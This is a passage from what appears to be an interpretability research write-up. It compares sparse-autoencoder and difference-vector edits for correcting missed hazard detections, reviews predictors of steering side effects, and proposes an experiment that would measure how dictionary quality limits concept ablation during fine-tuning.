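| Edit | Missed hazards corrected | Correct detections lost |
|---|---|---|
| 20 SAE features | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Difference vector, strength 1 | 5 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
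| Random vector, strength 1 | 7 of 79 | 7 of 65 |
| Random vector, strength 5 | 3 of 79 | 9 of 65 |
| Difference vector, strength 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

We can learn very little about good dictionaries from the SAE result. Basu and colleagues trained their dictionary on only 62,662 tokens, while the SAEBench dictionaries were trained on 500 million. About 1,455 of the dictionary's 16,384 features were active on each token, which is not very sparse, and 3,695 features were statistically associated with hazards. Basu and colleagues suggest that later layers compensated for the edit, but a simpler possibility is that changing 20 features out of so many did too little to matter.

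The difference vector is more informative because it didn't depend on the dictionary. Even at its best, it left 76% of the missed hazards uncorrected, so a poor dictionary can't be the only obstacle. But the vector may not have been the best direction, since its cosine with the direction separating hazardous from harmless cases was only 0.50.

The gap between knowledge and behaviour was also smaller than it first appeared. Basu and colleagues searched the answers for keywords, and a better search raised the model's measured detection rate from 45% to 73%. Their task was to make a model act on information it already had, whereas concept ablation during fine-tuning is meant to prevent a new behaviour, which may be easier or harder. Basu and colleagues suggest that methods that change the weights might succeed where edits at inference fail, but they did not test any such methods.

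### Measuring the edit instead of the dictionary

Measures of a particular edit seem more useful than general scores for a dictionary. Filtering features by their effect on the output improved steering far more than we would have expected from interpretability scores. Gradients predicted the effects of ablations well, and they are useful for steering too. Guo and colleagues found that a feature's coefficient in a linear probe could overstate the effect of a small steering edit by a factor of more than 100, while the gradient tracked that effect closely.

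Researchers may even be able to predict side effects before making an edit. In *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, Duan (2026) steered 300 features in each of four models at inference. He measured how consistently each feature pushed the output in one direction and how many features it disturbed at a later layer, then tried to predict both from statistics that require no steering.

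In GPT-2 small, the best predictor of disturbance was crowding (rank correlation 0.47), which measures how closely a feature's direction aligns with those of its nearest neighbours. This fits the formula for collateral damage, because a direction in a crowded region is more likely to overlap with something else. In Llama-3.1-8B and Pythia-70M, however, disturbance correlated more strongly with how much the feature's direction directly affects the output tokens than with crowding, with correlations of 0.46 and 0.39 for the direct effect.

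Duan also used combinations of these statistics to pick features that should steer cleanly, and tested them on new text. In Llama, the features predicted to be clean disturbed 26% fewer later features, relative to the size of their effect on the output, than those predicted to be messy, but their effects were no more consistent. In Gemma-2-2B the reduction was only 4%. The predictions therefore must be refitted for each model and dictionary. They also cover only disturbances that show up in another dictionary's features, so they would miss damage outside that dictionary.

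All of these measures could help people choose what to ablate, but they describe the model only as it was before fine-tuning.

### An experiment that would measure the bound

None of these studies compared the results of fine-tuning a language model with dictionaries of different quality. A direct test would repeat the same fine-tuning task and change only the directions that the projection removes. Each run would remove the same number of directions at the same layer and continue until the training loss levelled off. Researchers would then turn off the projection and measure the unwanted trait, performance on the intended task and skills close to the concept.

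| Directions removed | What the runs would show |
|---|---|
| None | How much of the trait ordinary fine-tuning produces |
| Random directions | Whether removing any directions is enough |
| Random features from the best dictionary, about as active as the chosen ones | Whether the choice of features matters |
| Chosen features from dictionaries of several grades | Whether results improve with quality |
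| Supervised directions, computed from contrasting examples | What is possible without a dictionary |
| Supervised directions rotated by known angles | How much leakage and damage matter by themselves |

The grades of dictionary should differ as little as possible apart from quality. Researchers could use the partly random dictionaries and vary how close the directions must stay to their random starting points. Raising the required cosine from 0.8 to 0.95 lowered the variance explained from 78.5% to 69.1%. Researchers could also stop a dictionary's training early. Karvonen and colleagues found that most of the improvement on many measures came in the first 50 million tokens, so training for the lower grades would have to stop well before then.

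Rotated directions would separate the effect of leakage from that of damage. Rotating a concept's single supervised direction by 30 degrees gives a leakage of 0.25. If the rotation is towards a random direction, ablating the rotated direction should do little other damage. If it is towards a skill worth keeping that was perpendicular to the concept, the ablation also removes 25% of the skill's squared length. Comparing the two would show how much the damage adds when the leakage is the same.

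The choice of features needs as much care as the dictionaries, because better selection alone can more than double a steering score. The experiment could select features from every dictionary in two ways. The first would take the features closest to the supervised direction, which tests what the dictionary contains. The second would use labels and attribution scores without that direction, which tests the procedure people would follow in practice. A large gap between their results would suggest that selection is the problem.

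To put the results on a common scale, let R be the rate of the trait with random directions, S the rate with supervised directions and D the rate with features from a dictionary. Then

share of the achievable benefit = (R − D) ÷ (R − S)

If R is 28%, S is 2% and D is 10%, the dictionary achieves 69% of the benefit. If this share rose steadily with the dictionary's grade, dictionary quality would be limiting the method on this task. If even the rough dictionaries came close to 100%, quality would hardly matter. If the supervised directions did no better than random ones, the share would be meaningless, and the ablation itself would be the limit. The share can also exceed 100%, because supervised directions can miss parts of a concept that a dictionary contains. Task performance needs a separate comparison.

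The answer may depend on the training data, so the experiment needs at least two datasets: one that the model can fit without learning the trait, and one that it can fit only by learning the trait. The earlier calculation predicts that better directions would mainly delay the trait on the second dataset, so measuring the trait only once, early in training, would exaggerate the value of a good dictionary.

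Each condition would also need several runs. If the trait's rate has a standard deviation of five percentage points across identical runs, five runs per condition give a standard error of about 3.2 points for the difference between two conditions. That is enough to detect a fall from 28% to 10%, but it would often miss differences of less than about nine points. Fitting a trend across all the grades would use the same runs more efficiently than comparing each grade with the next.
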